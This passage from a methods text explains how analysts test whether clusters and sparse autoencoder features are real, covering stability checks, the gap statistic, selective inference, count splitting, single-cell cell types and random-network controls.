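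The held-out test checks whether groups found in some of the data predict the groups in the rest. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, a guide for scientists who use these methods. The analyst sets aside part of the data at the start and clusters the two parts separately. The analyst then trains a classifier on the remaining data, treating its groups as correct labels, and uses the classifier to assign each held-out item to one of those groups. These assignments are compared with the groups that clustering found in the held-out data. A high adjusted Rand index means that the two clusterings drew the boundaries between groups in about the same places.

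Chang and colleagues tested their advice on 3,286 stars from a survey of the Milky Way. All the stars belonged to globular clusters, which are dense balls of stars that formed together. They wanted to group the stars by chemical make-up to find shared origins. Earlier studies of such data had found different numbers of groups, and several reported doubts that anyone could group the stars with confidence.

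The team set aside 658 stars and used the other 2,628 to choose a method. In each comparison they drew two random subsamples and prepared each in a randomly chosen way, for instance with 7, 11 or 19 chemical elements and with one of two methods for filling in missing values. They clustered both and computed the adjusted Rand index on the stars in both subsamples. They did this for several clustering methods and for every number of groups from 2 to 30. Varying the preparation tests the effect of choices such as whether to measure in feet or yards, which drawing new samples alone would not test.

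The most stable result was two groups of stars, one iron-rich and one iron-poor. Astronomers already knew about this division, which separates younger stars from older ones, so the team turned to the next most promising result, eight groups from k-means, and examined each group separately. Groups 1, 2, 6 and 8 reappeared reliably when the team repeated the analysis, and they also did well on the stars the team had set aside. The other four did not, and the team advised against interpreting them.

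Two of the surviving groups have some outside support. Astronomers had assigned many of the stars to globular clusters by their positions. The program grouped the stars by chemistry alone, yet group 1 contains 98.8 per cent of the stars from one globular cluster, and group 2 contains all the stars from another. But Chang and colleagues accept that the chemistry of Milky Way stars varies continuously, so even a reliable group may be just one part of a continuum, with no gap at its edges.

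### How stable results usually are

One case can't show how often repeating an analysis produces the same groupings. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) studied the question using 25 standard datasets, about half of them for clustering. They repeated each analysis 100 times, either on a different random part of the data or with added noise, and compared the results within each method and between methods.

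Clustering gave more consistent results than the other kind of result the team tested, rankings of which measurements matter most to a prediction. But no clustering method was the most stable on every collection, and neither the number of items nor the number of measurements predicted which method would be. When different methods were applied to the same data, their agreement index was mostly around 0.5. It reached only 0.81 even between k-means and a version of it that differs only in choosing its starting centres more carefully. When the team drew different parts of the data, single linkage gave the least consistent groups on average. A form of single linkage was among the methods that satisfied the tree version of Kleinberg's conditions, so satisfying those conditions doesn't guarantee that a method will be stable in practice.

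Most of these collections came with known classes, which the clustering programs did not use. In one collection of breast cancer data, after the team had reduced the data to fewer dimensions, the groups matched the known classes no better than chance, yet they were moderately stable. The groups may still be meaningful, since tumours can differ in more than one way, but their stability did not show that the programs had found the known classes.

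Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026), in *ERICA*, offer a score that also shows which groups and which items are unreliable. They first cluster all the data to get reference groups. Then they draw a random 80 per cent of the items, cluster those, match the new groups to the reference groups by their centres, and assign each of the remaining items to one of the new groups. They do this 200 times. An item gets left out about 40 times, and if it lands in group A on 30 of those occasions and in group B on 10, its share for its usual group is 0.75. Write $s_i$ for this share, and $C_k$ for the set of items whose usual group is $k$. With $K$ groups, the score is

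$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}s_i$$

The score is 1 if every item always lands in the same group. The paper gives $1/K$ as the value for random assignment, but this assumes that random assignments are spread perfectly evenly across the groups, which they rarely would be. In 40 tosses of a coin, the more common side comes up about 56 per cent of the time on average, so a score of 0.56 for two groups would not be evidence of consistency.

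On artificial data made from four overlapping clouds of points, the method found the right number of groups with K-means in 14 of the 15 versions, with repeatability scores of at least 0.93. In the other version, which was small and noisy, with 100 items and 1,000 measurements, it chose two groups. This wrong result scored 0.992, higher than several of the correct ones.

Influential studies had used clustering to divide breast cancer into four molecular subtypes. Sorooshyari and colleagues next ran three clustering methods on each of three collections of gene measurements from breast tumours (Mainz, Transbig and VDX). They ran each method once with all 22,283 gene measurements and once with only three genes, and allowed between two and eight groups. The table gives the number of groups they chose, with the score in brackets. Ward's linkage builds a tree by joining the groups whose merger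 adds least to the sum of squared distances.

| Data | K-means | Ward's linkage | Single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz, all genes | 2 (0.75) | 6 (0.64) | 2 (0.91) |
| Mainz, three genes | 6 (0.82) | 6 (0.77) | 3 (0.82) |
| Transbig, all genes | 2 (0.88) | 7 (0.60) | 7 (0.68) |
| Transbig, three genes | 7 (0.79) | 7 (0.79) | 8 (0.72) |
| VDX, all genes | 5 (0.54) | 2 (0.87) | 6 (0.69) |
| VDX, three genes | 6 (0.83) | 6 (0.78) | 7 (0.67) |

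None of the 18 analyses selected four groups. When the team used k-means to force the full VDX data into four groups, the groups' reliability scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.49, so a typical tumour landed in its usual group less than half the time.

The rule for choosing the number of groups may cause part of the disorder in the table. Because a score like this one tends to favour too few groups, the authors choose the largest number whose score is at least as high as the score for one group fewer. A slight rise from six groups to seven is then enough to select seven, even if the score for seven is low. The low scores for four groups in VDX do not depend on this rule and are more worrying. The authors call replicability necessary but not sufficient for a reliable finding.

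### Why a wrong grouping can be perfectly stable

In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* why a wrong grouping can be so repeatable. Many clustering methods look for the grouping with the lowest value of some quantity, such as the sum of squared distances in k-means. Suppose that for the whole population, as opposed to one sample from it, a single grouping $C^*$ has the lowest value. With a large enough sample, a good program will return something very close to $C^*$. Write $A(S_1)$ and $A(S_2)$ for its results on two samples and $d$ for the disagreement between groupings. Then

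$$d(A(S_1), A(S_2)) \le d(A(S_1), C^*) + d(C^*, A(S_2))$$

Both terms on the right shrink towards zero as the samples grow, so the two results must come to agree. This holds even if $C^*$ has the wrong number of groups, or if there are no groups to find.

Their simplest example is a population spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which has no groups. For any $k$, k-means still has exactly one best solution, which cuts the line into $k$ equal pieces, and large samples will produce those pieces every time.

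In another example, the population plainly forms two groups, with half spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. If an analyst asks for three groups, k-means has to split one of them. Centres at 2, 13 and 15 are exactly as good as centres at 1, 3 and 14, and different samples will favour different solutions. The result is therefore unstable, as one would hope when the number of groups is wrong. But if a little of the population moves from the left half to the right, splitting the right half becomes the single best solution, and the mistaken three-way division becomes stable.

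Collecting more data makes this worse. If 51 per cent of the population is on the right, two samples of 100 will often disagree about which half to split, while two samples of 100,000 will nearly always agree. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that this kind of instability reveals symmetry in the data. Since real data are rarely symmetric, they don't think stability is suitable for choosing the number of groups.

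Von Luxburg, one of the three, later called this conclusion "distressing" but thought it applied mainly to an idealised situation. Her overview gives two reasons why stability may work better in practice.

One of them, which she credits to Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby, concerns how fast the disagreement vanishes. When there is a single best solution, disagreement shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Disagreement multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ therefore settles at a number that depends on $k$ as the sample grows. If that number is 0.5 for three groups and 2 for four, then with 10,000 items the disagreements will be 0.005 and 0.02, which are both tiny but differ by a factor of four.

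This number depends largely on where the boundaries between groups run. Boundaries shift slightly from sample to sample, and every item they pass over changes groups. A shifting boundary passes over more items in a crowded region than in a gap. If an analyst asks for too many groups, a boundary has to run through the middle of a real group, which produces more disagreement. Asking for too few merges real groups and leaves the boundaries in the gaps. On this account, checking stability can reveal too many groups but usually not too few, which fits both the two-way division of the stars and the artificial data where two groups scored 0.992.

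Even this is only a tendency. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that disagreement can be large only if many items lie close to the boundaries, but they also found cases where a boundary runs through a crowded region and the result is still stable. Von Luxburg regards those cases as artificial. Ben-David and von Luxburg also warn that, without strong assumptions about the population, nobody can guarantee that the stability measured on a finite sample is close to the true value.

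The other reason is that actual k-means programs often miss the best solution. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) shows that if every real group contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the groups where they began. With two well-separated groups and three starting centres, one group gets two centres and ends up split. The random start determines which one, so about half of the runs will split one group and half the other, even if one split is slightly better. This disagreement is a sign that $k$ is wrong, and it arises because the program can miss the best solution. An analyst who runs k-means from many starting points and keeps only the best result, as people often do, will not see the disagreement.

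*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) adds a second condition to detect when a program has found too few groups. The groups must be stable, and no group may itself contain a stable division. If a program has merged two real groups, the result fails this condition because the merged group splits the same way each time the analysis is repeated. But the condition works only if a group with no inner structure divides unstably, and the evenly filled line has no such structure yet divides the same way every time when samples are large.

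A doctor cannot rely on groups that change with each new sample, as in VDX, but groups that always return may not reflect gaps between kinds of tumour either. K-means may also return the same groups each time because there is one best way to divide data that has no gaps.

### Matching the features of two sparse autoencoders

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder the same way, by training it twice on the same network and text with different random seeds. The two dictionaries will list their features in different orders, so researchers first have to work out which features correspond.

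Since each feature is a direction, researchers compare features by the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most studies count features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That sounds lax, but directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly all close to perpendicular. In a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign.

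Pairing each feature with its nearest counterpart can match several features to the same one. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Both A1 and A2 are nearest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6, because the alternative totals 1.0.

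Paulo and Belrose (2025) used this method in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each feature has a direction in the decoder and another in the encoder, which detects when the feature is present. They matched the decoder directions and the encoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

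For Pythia 160M, a small language model built for research, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each had 42 per cent of their features in common. For Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had 30 per cent in common. Both runs in each pair used the same text. The Pythia runs also processed it in the same order, so only the seed could account for the difference between their dictionaries.

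Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, making nine in all. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary, or more than 11,000, had no partner in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the network's activity and not a complete list of the features the network really uses. The evidence strongly supports the second point. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature of a model and then check, for example, that it would never lie. If a second run finds thousands of features that the first one missed, a feature's absence from one dictionary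 is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

It is harder to say whether the unshared features are artefacts of training. Many of them responded to recognisable things, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, so two runs might each learn a different subset of the patterns present in the network. In that case, all the features would reflect real patterns in the network, and only the selection would depend on the run.

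### Which parts come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears when training is repeated. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and checked each feature in one dictionary against the other 95. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of them. Roughly half of the features had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, while about 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only the decoder directions.

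The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, also contributed little to the dictionary's performance. The team removed some features from the dictionary and measured how well the remaining ones rebuilt the network's activity, and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

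These features individually differ from run to run, but together they occupy much the same part of the space, in the same way that two people might draw different pairs of axes on the same table top. The pictures of discs that varied in size and brightness had this ambiguity too, since a rotated pair of factors described them equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run accounted well for those of another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

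By the paper's measure, the unstable features take up about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Two regions this large would overlap a good deal by chance, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be for a single plane.

To see whether shared regions could produce such instability, the team made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in all directions and 20 lay in one plane. Different training runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Each of the 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, although every run found roughly the right region. The team recovered some of those 20 with a separate procedure. A feature that changes with the seed may therefore represent something definite that ordinary training doesn't reliably recover. The team doesn't claim that all instability in real networks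 arises this way.

These results suggest that the stable features and the region shared by the unstable ones belong to the network, since both appear in dozens of independent runs. The proportion of stable features also collapses if GPT-2's weights are random. The particular directions of the unstable features within their shared region depend on the run.

Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. Most of those above are TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token and have no penalty on active features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK with the original design, which uses ReLU and a penalty, and with two variants. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

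| Type | Active features per token | Variation rebuilt | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The original design is by far the most stable and the least accurate. Its stability doesn't show that its features are the real ones, since a program that ignored its data and always returned the same dictionary would be more stable than any of these designs. The argument of Ben-David and colleagues applies here too. Runs will agree whenever the training objective has one clearly best solution, whether or not that solution reflects the network.

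Combining multiple runs can make the results more stable with little loss of accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it rebuilt the network's activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. The method resembles consensus clustering, but it counts how often features recur rather than how often pairs of items are grouped together.

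### Penalising large weights, and adding more data

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried the simpler remedy of adding a small penalty on the size of the numbers in the encoder and decoder, a common way to favour simpler solutions during training. On Pythia-70M, the share of features common to three seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's strict test, rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

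The penalty put most features out of use, and these percentages cover only those still in use. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. The percentage of shared features rose from 2 to 35, but their number rose only from about 330 (of 16,384) to about 600 (of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by finding a suitable size for the dictionary, and that a dictionary with about 1,500 features from the start would do nearly as well, but they did not test this. If they are right, many features in a large dictionary have more to do with the size the researcher chose than with the network.

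They also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the network's activity changed the network's text in the expected way. The success rate rose from 6.3 per cent without the penalty to 13 per cent with it. However, the test excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary because they had no usable description, and excluded none from the other sample. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the 13 per cent to 8.

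Training an autoencoder on more text might make the seed matter less. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2.2 per cent after 5 million tokens to 16.9 per cent after 25 million and 28.9 per cent after 50 million. But even when the dictionaries had few features in common with the reference, they rebuilt the network's activity almost as well as it did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right features, since two very different dictionaries can both achieve it.

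These figures may even make the method look better than it is, because the comparison varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem in earlier research, where features seemed to correspond well across the layers of a network, but all the dictionaries had started from the same seed.

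Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data will converge on the one trained on all of it, provided that training finds a best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition is identifiability again, and more text cannot make it true. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased their training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

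## Testing whether the pattern would appear where there is none

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even from pure noise. In 2019 the statistician Genevera Allen warned in Rice News' *Q&A with Genevera Allen* that many common machine-learning techniques always produce an answer and are not designed to report how uncertain it is. Repeating the analysis may not expose the problem, since k-means divides points spread evenly along a line into the same equal pieces every time. An analyst can instead run a null test, applying the same method to data without groups and checking whether the real result looks any different.

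### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, turned this comparison into a rule for choosing the number of groups. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances from the items to their centres when there are $k$ groups. This sum falls as $k$ grows, whatever the data, so a low value means little by itself. The gap statistic measures how much lower it is than on data without groups:

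1. Cluster the real data for each $k$ from 1 up to some maximum, and record $\log W_k$.
2. Make $B$ sets of reference data with as many items as the real data. In the simplest recipe, each new value is a random number between the smallest and largest real values of that measurement, with every value in the range equally likely.
3. Cluster each reference set in the same way, which gives sums $W^*_{kb}$ for $b = 1, \dots, B$.
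4. Calculate the gap for each $k$:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log W^*_{kb} - \log W_k$$

5. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k) \ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$. Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of $\log W^*_{kb}$ across the reference sets, multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + 1/B}$. It allows for the randomness of the reference data.

Take the population that has half its items between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. The reference data fill the whole range from 0 to 16. With very large samples, the average squared distances per item are:

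| Groups | Real data | Reference data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.33 | 21.33 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.39 |

The rule selects two groups because the gap rises sharply from one group to two and then falls. If the real data had been spread evenly along the line, the two middle columns would be identical, every gap would be zero, and the rule would select one group. The gap statistic therefore gives the right answer on the example where the stability check fails.

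The reference data have to resemble the real data in everything except grouping. If longer fish are also heavier, a plot of length against weight is a narrow diagonal band, and a box drawn around it is mostly empty. Compared with reference data that fill the box, even a single population would look tightly grouped. The usual remedy is to rotate the data so that their main directions line up with the sides of the box, draw the reference values there, and rotate them back. The program that R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes does this by default. (The same program also adds up plain distances by default, where Tibshirani and colleagues had proposed squared ones. According to the manual, somebody noticed this in 2016.)

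In *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011) describe several ways the statistic fails. They simulated two round clouds of points whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The rule found both clouds when the larger had up to four times as many points as the smaller, but only one when it had eight times as many. In another simulation, with 100 measurements per item, the gap kept rising with every extra group, so the rule never settled on a number of groups. Leaving out the logarithm fixed this but made the statistic worse at finding groups of unequal size.

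Analysts also disagree about what data without groups should look like. The SigClust method compares the data with a single bell curve, so it can mistake one population of some other shape for several. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, require only that the reference data have a single peak. They smooth the distribution of each measurement just enough to leave one peak, draw new values from the smoothed curve, and give those values the same correlations as the real data. This allows for more shapes, but the test would miss two real groups that overlap enough to form a single peak. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread do so when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart.

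### Comparing groups on the data that produced them

A more common check is to test whether the groups differ, but this test is badly misleading when the analyst uses the same data to find the groups and to compare them.

Suppose we take 100 draws from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at the middle. The upper 50 will average about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the lower 50 about −0.80. Within each half the variance is only $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$, because each half covers just one side of the curve. The usual $t$ statistic for comparing two averages is then

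$$t = \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{\sqrt{0.36/50 + 0.36/50}} \approx 13$$

A value above about 2 normally counts as significant, but here it is 13 even though there is only one population. With 10,000 draws it would be about 132. The standard test assumes that somebody chose the groups without looking at the data, but we put all the high values in one group and all the low values in the other.

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that setting some items aside does not help. Suppose we use 50 of the draws to find the boundary, split the other 50 at that boundary, and compare the two groups. One group is still high and the other low, because we split the draws by the same values we are comparing. The $t$ value falls only to about 9.

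### Selective inference

An ordinary p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, assuming the groups were chosen in advance. Gao and colleagues repair the test by calculating this probability only among data sets for which the clustering program would have returned the same two groups.

To find out which data sets qualify, they take the real data and slide the two groups together or apart along the line between their averages, leaving everything else unchanged. They then work out the distances at which the program would still return those groups. In one of their examples, the groups were 4 apart, and the program would have found them at any distance from 2.8 upwards. The p-value is therefore the chance of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8.

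Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the approach to k-means, and the same reasoning works on the split bell curve. Suppose that k-means has cut the 100 draws exactly at the middle. If the halves slide together by more than the space between the two middle draws, they overlap, and k-means would no longer return them. That space is typically about 0.025, so the difference between the averages, which is about 1.596, could have been as small as 1.571. For groups chosen in advance, the difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. If $Z$ is a draw from the standard bell curve, then

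$$p = \frac{P(|Z| \ge 1.596/0.2)}{P(|Z| \ge 1.571/0.2)} \approx 0.37$$

This is not evidence of two populations. For $p$ to fall below 0.05, the gap between the middle draws would have to be about three times its typical width. The corrected test depends on whether the gap at the boundary is unusually wide, which someone who believes in two separate groups should be able to show.

The method assumes that the random variation follows a bell curve, is independent from item to item, and has the same known spread for every measurement. Gao and colleagues also discuss what to do when the spread is unknown. To make the calculation feasible, they hold more of the data fixed than the argument requires, which can make the test miss real differences. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the method to one measurement at a time, which suits biologists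 who want to know which genes differ between two groups of cells.

A test can correctly reject the hypothesis that two groups have equal averages even when the groups are not separate kinds. If stars vary continuously in iron content, with no gap between two kinds of star, and astronomers measure it precisely, the test should still reject equal averages because the iron-rich half really does have a higher average than the iron-poor half.

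### Splitting the counts

When the measurements are counts, an analyst can split each count instead of splitting the items. Suppose a biologist has counted the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. A computer randomly assigns each molecule to table A or table B with equal probability. Both tables then cover all the cells, so the biologist can cluster the cells using A and compare the groups using B.

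This works if the counts for each cell follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, in which the variance equals the mean. The two halves of a Poisson count are independent, so a cell that happens to have a high count in A is no more likely to have one in B. For counts with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the covariance between the halves is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) = \frac{v - m}{4}$$

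If a gene has mean 10 and variance 30 within a single population of cells, its counts in the two halves have a correlation of 0.5. Cells that k-means groups together for their high counts in A will tend to have high counts in B, so the test again finds false differences. Each table also contains only about half of the molecules, which makes faint groups harder to find. Cells that vary along a continuum pass this test as easily as the selective one.

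### How many cell types?

Single-cell biologists face all of these problems at once. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in thousands or millions of individual cells, cluster the cells, and often treat the clusters as cell types. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard procedure. Researchers reduce the data with principal component analysis, link each cell to the cells most like it, and use the Leiden algorithm to look for densely linked groups. They then use UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map.

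None of these steps tests whether the groups would appear in a uniform population. According to *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025), most popular clustering tools include no such test, so researchers risk reporting too many groups or too few. The next step, finding genes that differ between clusters, often makes matters worse because it tests the groups on the same data that produced them. Gao and colleagues cite the function for this in Seurat, one of the most widely used packages, as an example. With thousands of genes, a meaningless division of the cells can easily produce a list of "significant" genes that makes it look like a discovery.

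It is hard to say how many published cell types are artefacts of this kind. *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) found that ignoring known sources of variation can make researchers overconfident about new cell types, and it builds a significance test into hierarchical clustering. That finding does not show how often such errors occur. When Rice News asked Allen what share of machine-learning discoveries in general could not be reproduced, she said the evidence was anecdotal and the extent unknown. Any estimate for cell types would also depend on the test used, since a test that assumes too little variation within a cell type will accept too many types.

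Several teams have built null data into the analysis. *ClusterDE* (2025) gives researchers a synthetic data set to analyze in parallel as a control, which preserves features of the real data, including the correlations between genes. If a gene appears to distinguish clusters just as strongly in the synthetic data, its difference in the real data is probably a product of the clustering. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities* describes a method that replaces a few cells with synthetic ones, clusters the data again, and uses the synthetic cells to judge how securely each real cell belongs to its group. The doubtful cells it identified included multiplets, which are two or more cells that the equipment measured as one.

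### The dispute about maps

Many readers first see a proposed cell type as a coloured cluster on a UMAP or t-SNE map. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data greatly, and that such maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. A simple geometric example supports the claim about distortion. If four cell types all differ equally from one another, no flat map can show it, because at most three points on a plane can be the same distance apart. If the four are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41 per cent longer than the sides.

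In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend the maps against Chari and Pachter, who had compared making them to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. Lause and colleagues agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but argue that distance is the wrong standard. They find that the maps can carry real biological information, as measured by whether cells keep their neighbours and whether known classes stay together.

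The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since neither side thinks readers can measure distances on the map. Lause and colleagues make a good case that cells shown close together are often alike, but this doesn't justify drawing conclusions from the white space between clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists among the known faults of these maps exaggerated differences between clusters, lost information about density, and apparent paths of development that don't exist. If biologists defined the known classes by clustering the same gene measurements, the fact that those classes stay together on the map is little evidence that they are separate types.

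### Networks that have learned nothing

For a sparse autoencoder, the equivalent of data without groups is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions they drew new weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and for another they used the weights from before training. As a control that should fail, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

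The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a label for each feature and then used the label to predict where the feature was active. In the largest model, the prediction scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also far closer between trained and random networks than between either of them and the control. In the smallest models, the prediction scores partly separated trained from random networks, which fits earlier research on single-layer networks.

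A random network can pass because it still converts each token into its own row of numbers. If a feature in such a network responds to the word "bridge", the label "bridge" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also suspect that random networks may add sparse structure of their own, and found some support for this in small artificial examples.

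One measure did separate trained from random networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It tended to stay low in random networks, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. But the noise control also had high entropy, so this measure can't identify abstract features by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2 that the share of stable features also distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

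### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they did the same with the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They compared all three with ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B.

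The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as full training. In one comparison it rebuilt 79 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, against 85 per cent for full training. In another its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90. It also did about as well on a test of editing facts, in which researchers replace the feature values for "Paris" with some of those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

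Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is weaker support for this than it looks, because those features were far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a quite different direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's activity would be nearly perpendicular, so features that stayed this close to their starting points could still have learned a lot.

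The fully frozen versions are a better control, and most of the measures distinguished them from trained autoencoders. The frozen versions rebuilt only 58 to 60 per cent of the variation. They scored around 0.6 on editing facts, compared with above 0.7 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7. Probing, which tests whether a single feature can pick out a concept such as a positive review, failed to separate them. In one setting a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and a frozen encoder scored 0.65. A dictionary with more than 70,000 features will probably contain one that matches the concept by chance.

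Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most common, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, but one of the other types recovered just 3 of the 3,200 while reconstructing about two thirds of the variation. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and real ones probably aren't, but they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing almost all of the true features.

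### Which of these tests are severe?

Watson takes his call for severe tests from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. He observes that people rarely test unsupervised results this way and that standards for them are poorly developed. Researchers can measure a test's severity by running it on null data, where they know the claim is false, and counting how often the claim passes anyway.

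By this measure, comparing clusters on the data that produced them is hardly a test, since the split bell curve passes nearly every time. Selective inference severely tests the claim that the groups differ by more than chance, because at the usual threshold a false claim passes 5 per cent of the time if the assumptions hold. It does not severely test the claim that the groups are separate types, since a continuum can pass. The gap statistic does better on an evenly filled continuum, but it may still wrongly indicate several clusters in a single population with a long tail. Mohajer and colleagues report that it can fail on data from exponential distributions, which have this shape.

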